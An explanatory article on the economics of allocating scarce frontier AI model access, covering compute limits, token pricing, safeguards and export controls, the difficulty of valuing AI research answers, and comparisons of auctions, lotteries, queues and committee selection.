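# Non-price allocation of access to scarce frontier AI models

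## What access to a frontier AI model is and how it is usually sold

Non-price allocation of access to frontier AI models means choosing who may use the most capable AI systems by some rule other than who pays most. Companies usually sell access to an AI model much as utilities sell electricity, with customers opening an account and paying for what they use. Since April 2026, however, several of the strongest models have been available first, or only, to users chosen by the developer or a government. These users include cybersecurity firms, life-science researchers and a set of organisations approved by the US government.

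A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. The threshold isn't fixed, so models drop out of the class as better ones arrive. In early November 2026 the class included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. None of them led on every test. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that Fable scored 49.1%, Astra 42.8% and Carbon 41.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's change to software is good enough to merge into a real project. But Carbon beat Fable on a test of business automation. Fable's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4% on the coding test, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Someone who has to wait one model generation can therefore be working with a much weaker tool, so it matters when people get access as well as whether they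 get it.

### Computing power and control over the model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Training a frontier model can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the model adds expense, because chips must calculate with the weights for every piece of text it reads or writes. The processing capacity needed for training and running a model is usually called compute.

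In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who formerly led work on compute at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, said that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the need for compute grows nearly a hundredfold. With most internet services, such as Google's office software, a heavy user costs the provider little more than a light one, but a person who uses an AI model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Supply can't catch up quickly because new data centres have to wait for chip factories, memory and gas turbines. The compute left for customers also depends on how much AI makers keep for themselves, and Heim cited reports that about 60% went to research and development.

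The maker's ability to choose its users depends on where the weights are. With hosted access, the weights stay on servers run by the maker or a cloud partner, and the user sends text over the internet and gets text back. The maker knows which account sent each request and can refuse the request, slow it down or pass it to a weaker model. In an open-weight release, the maker publishes the weights as a file. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, remove its safeguards and share it. A licence may forbid some of this, but the maker cannot disable the copies remotely.

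A company that hosts its own model can cut off every user at once, but it may not be able to cut off only some of them. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Under a similar order, the maker of an open-weight model could have taken down the download page, but copies already in circulation would have kept running. Any scheme for selecting users also needs a reliable way to tell who qualifies.

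### Sale by the token and by the month

Makers count a model's input and output in tokens, which are small pieces of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rough conversion of four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. Input is everything the user sends, including long documents and earlier parts of the conversation. Output is what the model writes, and it costs more. Charging by the amount used is called metered pricing.

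The table shows Anthropic's rates per million tokens in November 2026, except for the Sonnet row, which is from October. A cache read is input the system stored from an earlier request and can reuse cheaply.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Fast mode, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $16 / $80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $8 / $40 |
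| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.20 | none |

Take a one-hour coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, the quantities in Anthropic's own worked example. That is about 37,500 words in and 11,000 words out. On Fable 5.2 the bill comes to:

- Input: 50,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.40
- Output: 15,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.60
- Total: $1.00

The same session on Opus 5.5 costs $0.50. If 40,000 of the input tokens are cache reads, the Fable bill falls to about $0.69. The price does not depend on what the code is worth, so a repair to a bank's payment system costs the same as a program that fails to run if both take the same number of tokens.

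List prices vary in other respects. Fast mode doubles the rate, batch processing halves it for customers willing to wait, and processing confined to the United States adds 10%. Large customers can negotiate, and academic discounts may be available. Competition also affects rates. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, wrote that the November cut, which took Fable 20% below GPT-6 Astra, came during an industry price war.

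The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. Users can set how much effort a model puts into a task, and more effort generally uses more tokens. Franzen reported that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task at its High setting and $44.70 at Max, where it scored lower than at the setting just below. Opus 5.5, whose tokens are half the price, cost $12.82 per task at Max, where its score came close to Fable's score at High.

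Individuals more often pay by the month. NoCode MBA's *Claude Pricing 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic's Pro plan at $20, and AI Toolbox (2026) lists the larger Max and Ultra plans at $100 and $200. These fees are flat, but the cost of serving a subscriber rises with every use. As Heim pointed out, a subscriber paying $20 often uses more compute than $20 can buy, so the plans cap usage. They also ration the best model separately. Anthropic leaves Fable out of its free plan, makes Pro subscribers buy extra credits for it, and lets Max and Ultra subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. Max and Ultra, unlike Pro, also give subscribers priority when traffic is high. The monthly fee therefore determines a subscriber's place in a rationing system as well as how much they can use.

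### What a grant of access contains

Access is permission to use a model under certain terms. Those terms can differ considerably between two customers who pay the same rate for the same model.

One term is the date on which use can begin. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and opened it first to selected cybersecurity defenders, through a programme called Fairwind. Twelve days later, most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model could still use only another version, Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's strongest class of model, Mythos, reached the public sooner than its first restrictions suggested. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version followed the restricted model in less than three months.

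Access also varies in how much a customer can use the model. Customers who pay by the token face limits on how many requests they can send, and those who need more than the highest standard tier allows must contact sales. The allowance can also change for the same customer, plan and model. When Fable 5 came back after the June suspension, several plans included it for up to half of the weekly limit until 7 July. After that, subscribers had to buy credits to use it.

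Safeguards determine which of the model's abilities a user can reach. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous. The company deliberately sets them to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added after the June suspension flagged even more harmless coding and debugging work. On Fable 5.2, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 5, both of which are less capable. A security engineer with access to Fable 5.2 may therefore get some answers from an older model.

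Terms of use also limit what the user may do with the model. Anthropic applies its full Usage Policy even to security specialists it has vetted and given wider abilities. By default, they may use the models only for internal work, such as examining their own organisation's code, and must apply separately to go further. Such limits have little effect unless the maker can see what users do, so under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, although some organisations have exemptions.

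The maker of a model can also withdraw access after selling it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, then restored it to users worldwide on 1 July. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, after the government approved this on 26 June. Other members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving a small group of organisations its strongest model, were still waiting at the end of June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. A business that has built a product on a hosted model faces the risk of another such interruption, which does not appear in any price list.

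### Why makers hold models back

Discussions of restricted access often treat a shortage of compute, the danger of misuse and the maker's interest in protecting its business as a single problem, though each requires a different remedy.

A shortage of compute limits how much everyone can use. In late March 2026 some of the heaviest users of Claude were using up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their session limits faster at peak times. More chips or higher prices would ease this kind of shortage. Heim expected prices to rise eventually, but thought that for the time being companies preferred to limit use so that everybody could have some. Who the user is hardly matters in such a shortage, because a token used for a recipe takes up capacity just as one used for cancer research does.

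When a developer limits access to prevent misuse, the user's identity and purpose matter a great deal, and building more data centres would not reduce the risk. Anthropic, for example, says it limits Fable 5.2 because people could use its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to mount large cyberattacks or build biological weapons.

Commercial motives for restricting access are harder to document, since outsiders mostly have to infer them. A maker may want to keep its best model for its own products or away from rivals. The clearest case is preventing distillation, in which a developer copies a better model by training a cheaper one on its answers. Axios reported that Fable 5 reroutes requests of this kind. Rerouting could serve both commercial and safety aims, because a copy could cut into the maker's sales and could also carry dangerous abilities into a model without safeguards.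 Competition also discourages restrictions. A company in a price war and heading for a stock-market listing, as Anthropic was in November 2026, has good reason not to turn paying customers away.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two November releases as the same underlying model, sold at the same price but with different safeguards. A token from Mythos should therefore take about as much compute as a token from Fable, so a compute shortage cannot explain why any customer can buy Fable while Mythos requires an application. The risk of misuse explains the difference well. The reason for restricting the first Mythos model, released to a small group in April 2026, is less clear. Anthropic said then that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release, but the company had been short of compute only weeks earlier, and that alone would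 have been a reason to start small. The reason matters to customers waiting for access because it affects how long they may have to wait. New data centres can end a shortage and better safeguards can reduce a danger, but a restriction that protects the maker's sales might outlast both.

### Four questions about any scheme

Every way of choosing users, including sale at a posted price, gives some answer to the same four questions:

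- What is scarce?
- Who chooses?
- By what criterion?
- What must the chosen user do in return?

Access may be scarce because compute is limited, or because permission to use a dangerous ability is restricted even though the maker could supply it to many more people. The maker, an outside panel or a government may decide who gets access, and the criterion they apply may differ from the one they announce. Users may have to share data or report results as well as pay.

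Compute is the scarce resource for Claude Fable 5.2, and customers get access by paying the posted rate and accepting the safeguards and the storage of their data. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with fewer safeguards, and permission to use it is scarce. Anthropic chooses among applicants based on whether their work in cybersecurity or biomedical research is beneficial. Those it accepts pay the same rate and agree to conditions on how they use the model.

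## When the worth of an answer cannot be known on delivery

A price can steer a scarce good towards the people who gain most from it, but only if buyers have some idea of what they will gain. A customer who buys a web page written by Claude Fable 5.2 can look at it and decide whether it was worth the money. But if the customer asks the model which of several proteins to target with a new drug, they may be no better able to judge the answer's worth after reading it, however fluent it is.

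### Arrow's paradox

Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A chemist who has found a cheaper way to make a dye can't prove this to a factory's managers without describing the method, and once they have heard the description they can use it.

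Arrow allowed an exception for sellers who keep property rights over the use of their information, as a patent holder does, because their buyers can look first and pay later. But he doubted that any law could protect information completely, because people reveal part of it whenever they use it, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Buyers therefore often have to decide without looking. Arrow thought they might judge information by the average past value of its class, which would lead them to buy the wrong amount. Information would also go to the wrong buyers, since the same item can be worth a great deal to one person and nothing to another.

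The misdirection matters most for access to AI models. Suppose two laboratories want the same answer about a protein, but only one has the equipment to test it, so the answer is worth far more to that laboratory. If both go by the average value of such answers, they will offer the same price, and the seller can't tell from their offers which should have it. The laboratory with more cash or more optimism will probably get it.

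Arrow's sellers already have the information and hide it until somebody pays, but an AI model writes its answer only after the customer asks. The customer pays for the tokens however the answer turns out, so the model's maker doesn't have to worry about customers who read the answer and then refuse to pay. The maker may also know as little as the customer about what the answer is worth, in which case rules that force sellers to disclose what they know don't help.

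### When a buyer can judge quality

Economists also classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which buyers can judge before they pay, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers cannot reliably judge even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example, since a driver whose car now runs well still can't tell whether it needed the new part.

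AI companies sell all three:

| Kind of good | When the buyer can judge it | Examples from AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Search good | Before paying | Price per token, response speed, maximum length of a document |
| Experience good | Soon after delivery | A logo, a recipe, a short program that has to pass set tests |
| Credence good | Much later, or never without expert help | A legal memo, a security review that finds no flaws, a plan for a research project |

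The same output can belong in different rows for different buyers. A buyer who can't read Japanese has to trust a translation that a Japanese reader could check in minutes. Software can also belong in more than one row, because a program can pass every test its buyer thought of and still contain a fault. *The Graded Kilobyte* (Sarantinos, 2026) concludes that AI output is largely a credence good.

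The worth of some AI work can probably be known on delivery. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared AI work on freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and web apps, with what a paid professional had delivered. They judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good in 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best system when the test began. The success rate is low, but the evaluators could judge the work by examining the finished product. Some research can also be judged on delivery. Anthropic has built automated researchers that look for ways to correct one known fault in a model at a time. Each trains the faulty model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a benchmark score then shows whether the correction worked.

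Ease of checking may also explain which AI products sold first. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the earliest successes were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. Software can quickly check whether a mathematical proof in computer-readable form is valid, but mathematicians may need years to find out whether it leads to useful new work. Frontier models attract researchers partly because they might produce results of this kind.

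### What a token meter counts

Model makers bill by the token because the number of tokens is a fair guide to their costs. The energy needed to write an answer rises roughly in line with its length, so Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, call a fixed price per token a natural choice. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, treat the token as a physical quantity that typically takes about 1.8 joules to produce. They calculate that, on a high projection for 2028, electricity for AI in the United States alone could produce 225,000 tokens a day for every person on Earth. They argue that more computation cannot settle which questions are worth asking, so people would still have to decide that themselves.

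Artola Velasco and colleagues model the customer's gain as the value of the text minus the price of the tokens, and the gain of the provider, the company that runs the AI model, as that price minus its energy costs. Reporting more tokens for the same words raises the price without changing the text's value, and the customer sees only the finished text and the bill. For example, an AI model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

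Competition can strengthen this temptation. A dishonest provider could advertise a price per token 20% below a rival's, overstate its token count by 25%, and earn as much per answer as the rival while drawing away the rival's customers.

One safeguard would be to make providers reveal how likely the model was to produce each token, so that customers could challenge an odd-looking split. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard in general, but a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple program that divides tokens further and reports the new version only if the model could plausibly have produced it. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from open-weight models set to write with more randomness than usual. On a small Llama model, it inflated bills by up to 11.2% when the model could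 choose from a wide range of next tokens, and by 1.8% and 0.28% when the range was narrower. These tests show that a dishonest provider could overcharge this way, not that any company does.

Charging by the character would remove the motive to misreport tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that, if a bill is the sum of separate charges for each token, the provider gains nothing by misreporting only when every charge depends on the characters in the token. But they acknowledge that a provider could still earn more by having its model write longer answers. They also mention frauds other researchers have studied, such as adding tokens to the hidden reasoning a model does before it answers, or running a cheaper model than the one on the bill.

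Even when billing is honest, the maker earns more from a long answer than from an equally useful short one. Customers can also pay more for worse results, as happened with Fable 5.2's most expensive setting on the FrontierCode test.

Customers who can't judge quality may make a shortage worse. Sarantinos argues that they send every job, even a simple summary, to the most expensive model to be safe. If so, some of the demand for frontier models comes from customers who would do just as well with a cheaper one but have no way of finding this out.

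### How well people and models judge research

Research plans are among the hardest outputs to value. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), working with Anthropic, measured how far experienced researchers agree about them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety experiments. Researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for judgments in which the researchers had strong confidence.

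For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference on 77% of these pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed on 60%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so even 60% could be little better than guessing. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance.

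The human figure of 77% also needs careful interpretation. Baig and colleagues picked one researcher's score for each proposal at random, often from different people, and checked which proposal came out ahead. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but that was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs. The 77% also describes easy cases, since the selection had already removed close calls and hesitant judgments. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More time might have improved both scores.

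Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at this kind of work, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, SoundnessBench, from 1,099 real research proposals. They argue that benchmarks rarely test whether a model can recognise a faulty method before anyone spends money on it.

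Experts can also agree and still be wrong. Nobody ran the experiments in the TASTE pairs to see which proposal gave better results, so the proposals' true worth could be even harder to judge than the 77% suggests.

Finished work is easier to assess, at least for people who do the same work themselves. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on tasks that the research group Epoch AI took from its own work and graded by hand. None of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and Astra 65%, a gap that a customer relying on Epoch's index of benchmark results would have missed, because the two roughly tie on it. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Asking a model to grade the answers would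 therefore be a poor substitute for Epoch's staff, whose time is expensive.

### A thousand answers at $200 each

People may still buy answers when they don't know which ones are valuable. Suppose a company buys 1,000 research answers for $200 each, or $200,000 in total. One will prove to be worth $1 million and the rest nothing, but nobody will be able to tell which one until a year later.

- Cost: 1,000 × $200 = $200,000
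- Value after a year: $1,000,000
- Average value per answer: $1,000,000 / 1,000 = $1,000
- Average gain per answer: $1,000 − $200 = $800

A company that knows these figures and can afford to wait should buy all 1,000. At an interest rate of 10%, $1 million in a year is worth about $909,000 today, so the company could pay up to $909 an answer and still break even. Arrow made the same point about large corporations with many small research projects. The occasional success pays for the failures, so the corporation in effect insures itself.

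In practice nobody can count on exactly one success per thousand. If each answer independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the valuable kind, the risk of ending up with nothing depends heavily on how many answers a buyer can afford:

| Answers bought | Cost | Chance that none is valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $5,000 | 97.5% |
| 100 | $20,000 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | $200,000 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.7% |

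All four buyers have the same expected gain of $800 per answer. But the researcher with $5,000 will almost certainly lose the money, and a bank would have little reason to lend the researcher more against answers that nobody can value. The price favours buyers who can spread the risk, even if a small buyer's questions are just as good.

Uncertainty about the average does more damage. At $200 an answer, the buyer breaks even if one in 5,000 is valuable. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the average answer is worth $100 and the buyer loses half the money on average. Estimating the rate by buying answers is slow and expensive. A batch of 1,000 answers will contain nothing valuable 37% of the time if the rate is one in 1,000, and 90% of the time if it is one in 10,000. A buyer who spends $200,000 on such a batch, waits a year and finds nothing still can't rule out the higher rate.

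By the time a buyer learns what an answer was worth, the model will have changed. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.2 by November. Arrow's buyers could rely on past experience with a class of information, but a buyer of frontier research answers has only a year-old average of what answers from an older model were worth. If customers have to guess the average value of the current model's answers, the highest offers will tend to come from those who overestimate it most.

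The buyer must also be able to keep enough of the benefit. If $850,000 of the $1 million goes to patients or competitors, the average answer brings the company only $150, so the company will not pay $200 for it, even though the answers' total value to society is five times their cost.

### Paying by result

One possible fix is to charge customers later, and only for successful answers. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite work by Eden Saig and others on contracts that pay a provider according to the quality of its text, so that the provider gains nothing by secretly using a cheaper model. Such a contract works if someone can measure quality when the text arrives. But for the 1,000 research answers, the maker would have to wait a year and then collect at least 20% of the $1 million to recover its $200,000.

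Arrow warned that payment by results puts large risks on inventors, who can pass on only some of those risks. A big model maker can spread these risks better than a lone inventor because its customers together may ask hundreds of thousands of research questions. In the example, it could bear the risk that would ruin the researcher who has $5,000.

But the maker would have to find out which answers had succeeded. A customer who made $1 million from an idea might say it came from elsewhere, or from a year of laboratory work to which the model contributed one sentence. Anthropic usually keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would be far too short to settle such a dispute.

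Payment by result would also change what customers ask. Arrow compared this with fire insurance, which makes owners less careful about preventing fires. Researchers who paid nothing for failures would have little reason to leave out their worst questions, which use as much compute as good ones. The maker could charge part of the price in advance, as health insurers make patients pay part of a bill. It would also want to pick customers who seemed likely to succeed, as an investor chooses among research projects, and this would bring back the selection of users that a price was supposed to make unnecessary.

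### Certified quality and inspection before purchase

Sarantinos proposes to keep payment on delivery but change the unit of payment and the information that comes with it. Customers would pay per kilobyte of output, measured after compression with zstd, a standard program. Compression shrinks repetitive text, so padding an answer with repeated phrases would earn the seller little. Customers would pay nothing directly for input or the model's hidden reasoning. Sellers would have to recover those costs through the price of output, which would give them a reason to reach the same answer with less computation.

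A separate organisation would grade quality. It would generate new test questions with known answers and slip them into ordinary traffic, perhaps one request in 2,000, to check that sellers were still supplying what they had promised. The strongest publicly available model would define Grade-100, and others would receive lower grades. Buyers could then compare a kilobyte of Grade-97 text from several sellers. Sarantinos works for Veltisto.ai, which is developing the scheme commercially, so the optimism about demand comes from an interested party.

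The scheme would help with everyday work. A company might stop using scarce frontier capacity for summaries if it learned that a Grade-85 model could handle them. The scheme could also expose a provider that secretly ran a cheaper model. But it would do little for the 1,000 research answers. The grades describe a seller's output as a whole, and Sarantinos accepts that they don't guarantee anything about a single answer. All 1,000 could come from a Grade-100 model, and the buyer still wouldn't know which one was valuable. The testers also couldn't easily estimate how many research answers are valuable, because their hidden tests use questions whose answers they already know. For legal memos and other work without one right answer, Sarantinos would train a judge model on experts' comparisons. But the TASTE results show that experts may not agree well enough in research to train one.

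Like the token, the new unit doesn't measure how much an answer is worth. A valuable answer may be a single line naming the right molecule, while a mistaken 100-page report contains many more kilobytes even after compression.

Software agents could address Arrow's original paradox more directly. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. A customer gives a buying agent a question and a budget, and selling agents offer it passages from documents. The buying agent reads the most promising passages in full, buys those that seem worth their price and erases the rest from its memory. It can therefore judge information without keeping what it hasn't paid for, which no human buyer can promise to do.

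Rahaman and colleagues found that agents gave better answers when they could inspect passages before buying, and when they had larger budgets. Their market held passages from 725 research papers on language models. They had a model write each question from a passage that answered it, then kept the best 110 questions. The market therefore always held a good answer, and an agent could recognise it by reading.

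Frontier research lacks this property, and its economics also differ. In the bazaar the passages already exist, so an agent that rejects one wastes very little. When a frontier model writes a new answer, the maker uses the compute before anyone can inspect the result. If buyers could return answers they disliked, the maker would have to recover the cost of those answers from the ones it sold.

Inspection can also mislead a buyer who knows less than the seller. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One true fact raises the estimate to 40%, and a second fact brings it down to 20%. A seller whose payment depends on how useful the information looks at the time earns more by offering only the first fact.

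Their remedy is to let the buying agent shop for information about the information, at several levels, before it decides. An agent considering a claim that a food is poisonous might buy the further fact that boiling removes the poison. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a buyer who doesn't yet know what will be on offer would choose this procedure over the alternatives they allow. But the procedure can uncover only what some other seller knows, so it cannot help with the 1,000 answers, because nobody knows during the first year which one is valuable.

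### The cost of checking

Buyers could instead pay to learn an answer's worth sooner. Catalini and colleagues argue that checking, rather than intelligence, will limit what people gain from AI. In their economic model, the cost of getting a machine to do a task falls as compute and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of checking its work falls more slowly, because checking takes human time and sometimes requires waiting for results. Companies are then tempted to use unchecked work. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how fast the gap between the two costs is growing.

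The gain from the 1,000 answers depends on the cost of checking them. Suppose waiting won't reveal the valuable answer, so somebody has to test each one in a laboratory. Tests at $800 each would eliminate the $800,000 gain, but at $500 each the company would still make $300,000.

It might save money by having a judge screen the answers first. Suppose the judge goes through them in 500 pairs and keeps the better-looking answer from each, so that the company needs to test only half. The saving is $250,000, but the judge may throw away the valuable answer. If the screening itself costs nothing, the result depends on how often the judge is right:

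| Screening | Chance of keeping the valuable answer | Cost of answers and tests | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Judge who is right 77% of the time | 77% | $450,000 | $320,000 |
| Judge who is right 60% of the time | 60% | $450,000 | $150,000 |

The two accuracy figures are those of the human researchers and Fable 5 in the TASTE study, which measured agreement about clear-cut pairs of proposals. They are generous here because real research answers may be harder to compare. Even so, the better judge adds only $20,000, and the weaker one cuts the gain in half. Screening pays in this case only if the judge is right more than 75% of the time.

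Better tests would help more than weak judges would. Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the means of checking, including reliable data on what is true, as public goods. They also expect some companies to sell insured results and cover the loss if the AI's work is wrong. Such insurance needs a way to establish that the work was wrong, so it suits tax returns better than research ideas that nobody has followed up. Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to check AI, because similar systems can share blind spots. Epoch's finding that models favour their own output supports this warning.

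Checking answers also requires people who have learned how. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to give AI the routine work that now trains junior staff to become experts, which would leave fewer people able to check its output later. Checking could then become more expensive while the supply of answers grows.

### Choosing users when nobody can rank the answers

These problems are no reason to abandon prices for most uses of AI. A customer who buys a logo or a short program can judge it quickly and stop paying if it is poor. The argument applies only to uses where the worth of an answer becomes clear late and the buyer cannot pool the risk, estimate the average worth or collect enough of the benefit.

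A committee can't predict the worth of an answer any better than a buyer can. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described a similar problem with aircraft in a comment printed with Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, companies that wanted a contract from the US Army Air Corps built prototypes at their own expense, and the Air Corps flew them before choosing. Later the Air Force chose between drawings and estimates. Companies tended to overstate performance and understate costs at that stage, and the Air Force tended to favour the more optimistic bids. A committee that allocates access to a frontier model based on written proposals could make the same mistake.

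A committee may still judge the applicants when it cannot judge their future answers. It helps to know how much each applicant would spend to check a result. In the example, a laboratory that can test an answer for $100 would make $700,000 from the 1,000 answers, while one that pays $500 a test would make $300,000. If the more efficient laboratory knows this and has the money, it can outbid the other without a committee. Selection by a committee can do better than a price when that laboratory is short of cash.

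Funding research with cash might work just as well as allocating access without prices. A research fund could pay for 5,000 answers spread over many laboratories, with less than a 1% chance that none would be valuable, and leave the price per token as it is. Arrow similarly concluded that governments or other bodies that don't depend on profit would have to finance much research. But a fund can help only if the maker is willing to sell, so it can't buy access to a model withheld for fear of misuse. If compute is fixed in the short run, extra money may mostly raise the price.

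If someone must choose users, Arrow's account of research is a reason not to pick a few favourites at the start. He noted that when researchers begin, they know least about which line of work is best, so they should try many and drop the less promising ones as evidence arrives. He added that each decision should draw on everything learned so far, which requires information to move freely between projects. For access to a frontier model, this suggests giving many users small allowances, renewing them based on results, and requiring users to share what they find, including worthless answers.

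## Prices, lotteries and queues when the highest bidder is the wrong user

An auction can fill scarce places without a committee, an application form or any knowledge of what the bidders plan to do. If every bidder offers what a place is worth to it, the places go to those who gain most. Having to pay also deters bidders from exaggerating how much they want a place, as they all would if they could win one just by saying so. *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources* (Condorelli, 2013) gives the standard conclusion that selling is the best method if the aim is the welfare of the people who receive the good and an extra dollar matters equally to all of them.

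The argument for allocating by price fails when willingness to pay doesn't reflect social value, meaning the gain to the user plus any gain or loss to everyone else. A user may be short of cash, or most of the benefit may go to other people. Both problems can arise even when users, unlike buyers of credence goods, know exactly what a model's answers are worth to them.

### Five applicants for two places

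Suppose a model's maker has room for two more users and five apply. Each has a private value v for access, a budget b and an effect e on others, which is negative if its use does harm. An applicant can bid no more than the smaller of v and b, and society gains v + e if it gets a place.

| Applicant | Private value | Budget | Highest bid | Effect on others | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
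| Bank | $10,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Advertising agency | $8,000 | $30,000 | $8,000 | −$2,000 | $6,000 |
| Hospital laboratory | $9,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | +$6,000 | $15,000 |
| Maintainer of free software | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | +$18,000 | $20,000 |
| Hobbyist | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | 0 | $1,000 |

The best pair is the laboratory and the maintainer, whose places are worth $35,000 together. In an auction, the price rises to $3,000, where the laboratory runs out of money and only two bidders remain. The bank and the agency win, and society gains $16,000. Their payments, $6,000 in total, don't change this gain as long as a dollar does as much good in the maker's hands as in theirs. A lottery gives everyone a 40% chance, so on average it produces 40% of $52,000, or $20,800.

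In a queue, applicants compete by waiting. Suppose an hour of waiting costs the bank $200, the agency and the laboratory $100 each, the maintainer $50 and the hobbyist $10. The bank would then wait up to 50 hours, the agency 80, the laboratory 90, the maintainer 40 and the hobbyist 100. The laboratory and the hobbyist win by waiting 80 hours, when the agency gives up. Their places are worth $16,000 in total, but the waiting costs them $8,800.

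A planner could instead pay reviewers $600 an application to score merit. Suppose the scores are right half the time and random the other half, and the planner can't tell which. The planner would pick the best pair half the time and a random pair otherwise.

| Rule | Who gets the places | Average social value | Cost of waiting or review | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Bank, agency | $16,000 | 0 | $16,000 |
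| Lottery | Any two | $20,800 | 0 | $20,800 |
| Queue | Laboratory, hobbyist | $16,000 | $8,800 | $7,200 |
| Planner with noisy scores | Best pair half the time | $27,900 | $3,000 | $24,900 |
| Planner who knows everything | Laboratory, maintainer | $35,000 | 0 | $35,000 |

The auction does badly here because the effects on others are large. Without them, the auction would produce $18,000 out of a possible $19,000, and the lottery only $12,000.

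The planner's advantage depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If their scores are right less than 21% of the time, the lottery does better because it costs nothing to run. The errors may also be worse than random. If the reviewers' mistakes always favor the polished applications from the bank and the agency, the scores have to be right 41% of the time to match the lottery.

A planner who knew the effects on others could keep the auction and add a subsidy or charge equal to each effect. The maintainer could then bid $19,000. But the laboratory, with $3,000 of its own and a $6,000 subsidy, would lose to the bank by $1,000, so the result would be $30,000. The laboratory would also need a loan to make up for its lack of cash, because the subsidy corrects only for the benefit to others.

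### Unequal needs and unequal incomes

In 1977 Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, compared a market price with equal rations. He considered a fixed supply of something that society wants to reach the people who need it most, whatever their income. Each person buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

where p is the price, ε is the person's need compared with the average, and λ is how much an extra dollar matters to that person. A and B are constants, and λ is higher for poorer people. Ideally everybody would get the average amount plus ε. Equal rations ignore ε. A price responds to ε but also to λ, so the rich get too much. Weitzman measured each method's failure by its average squared distance from the ideal:

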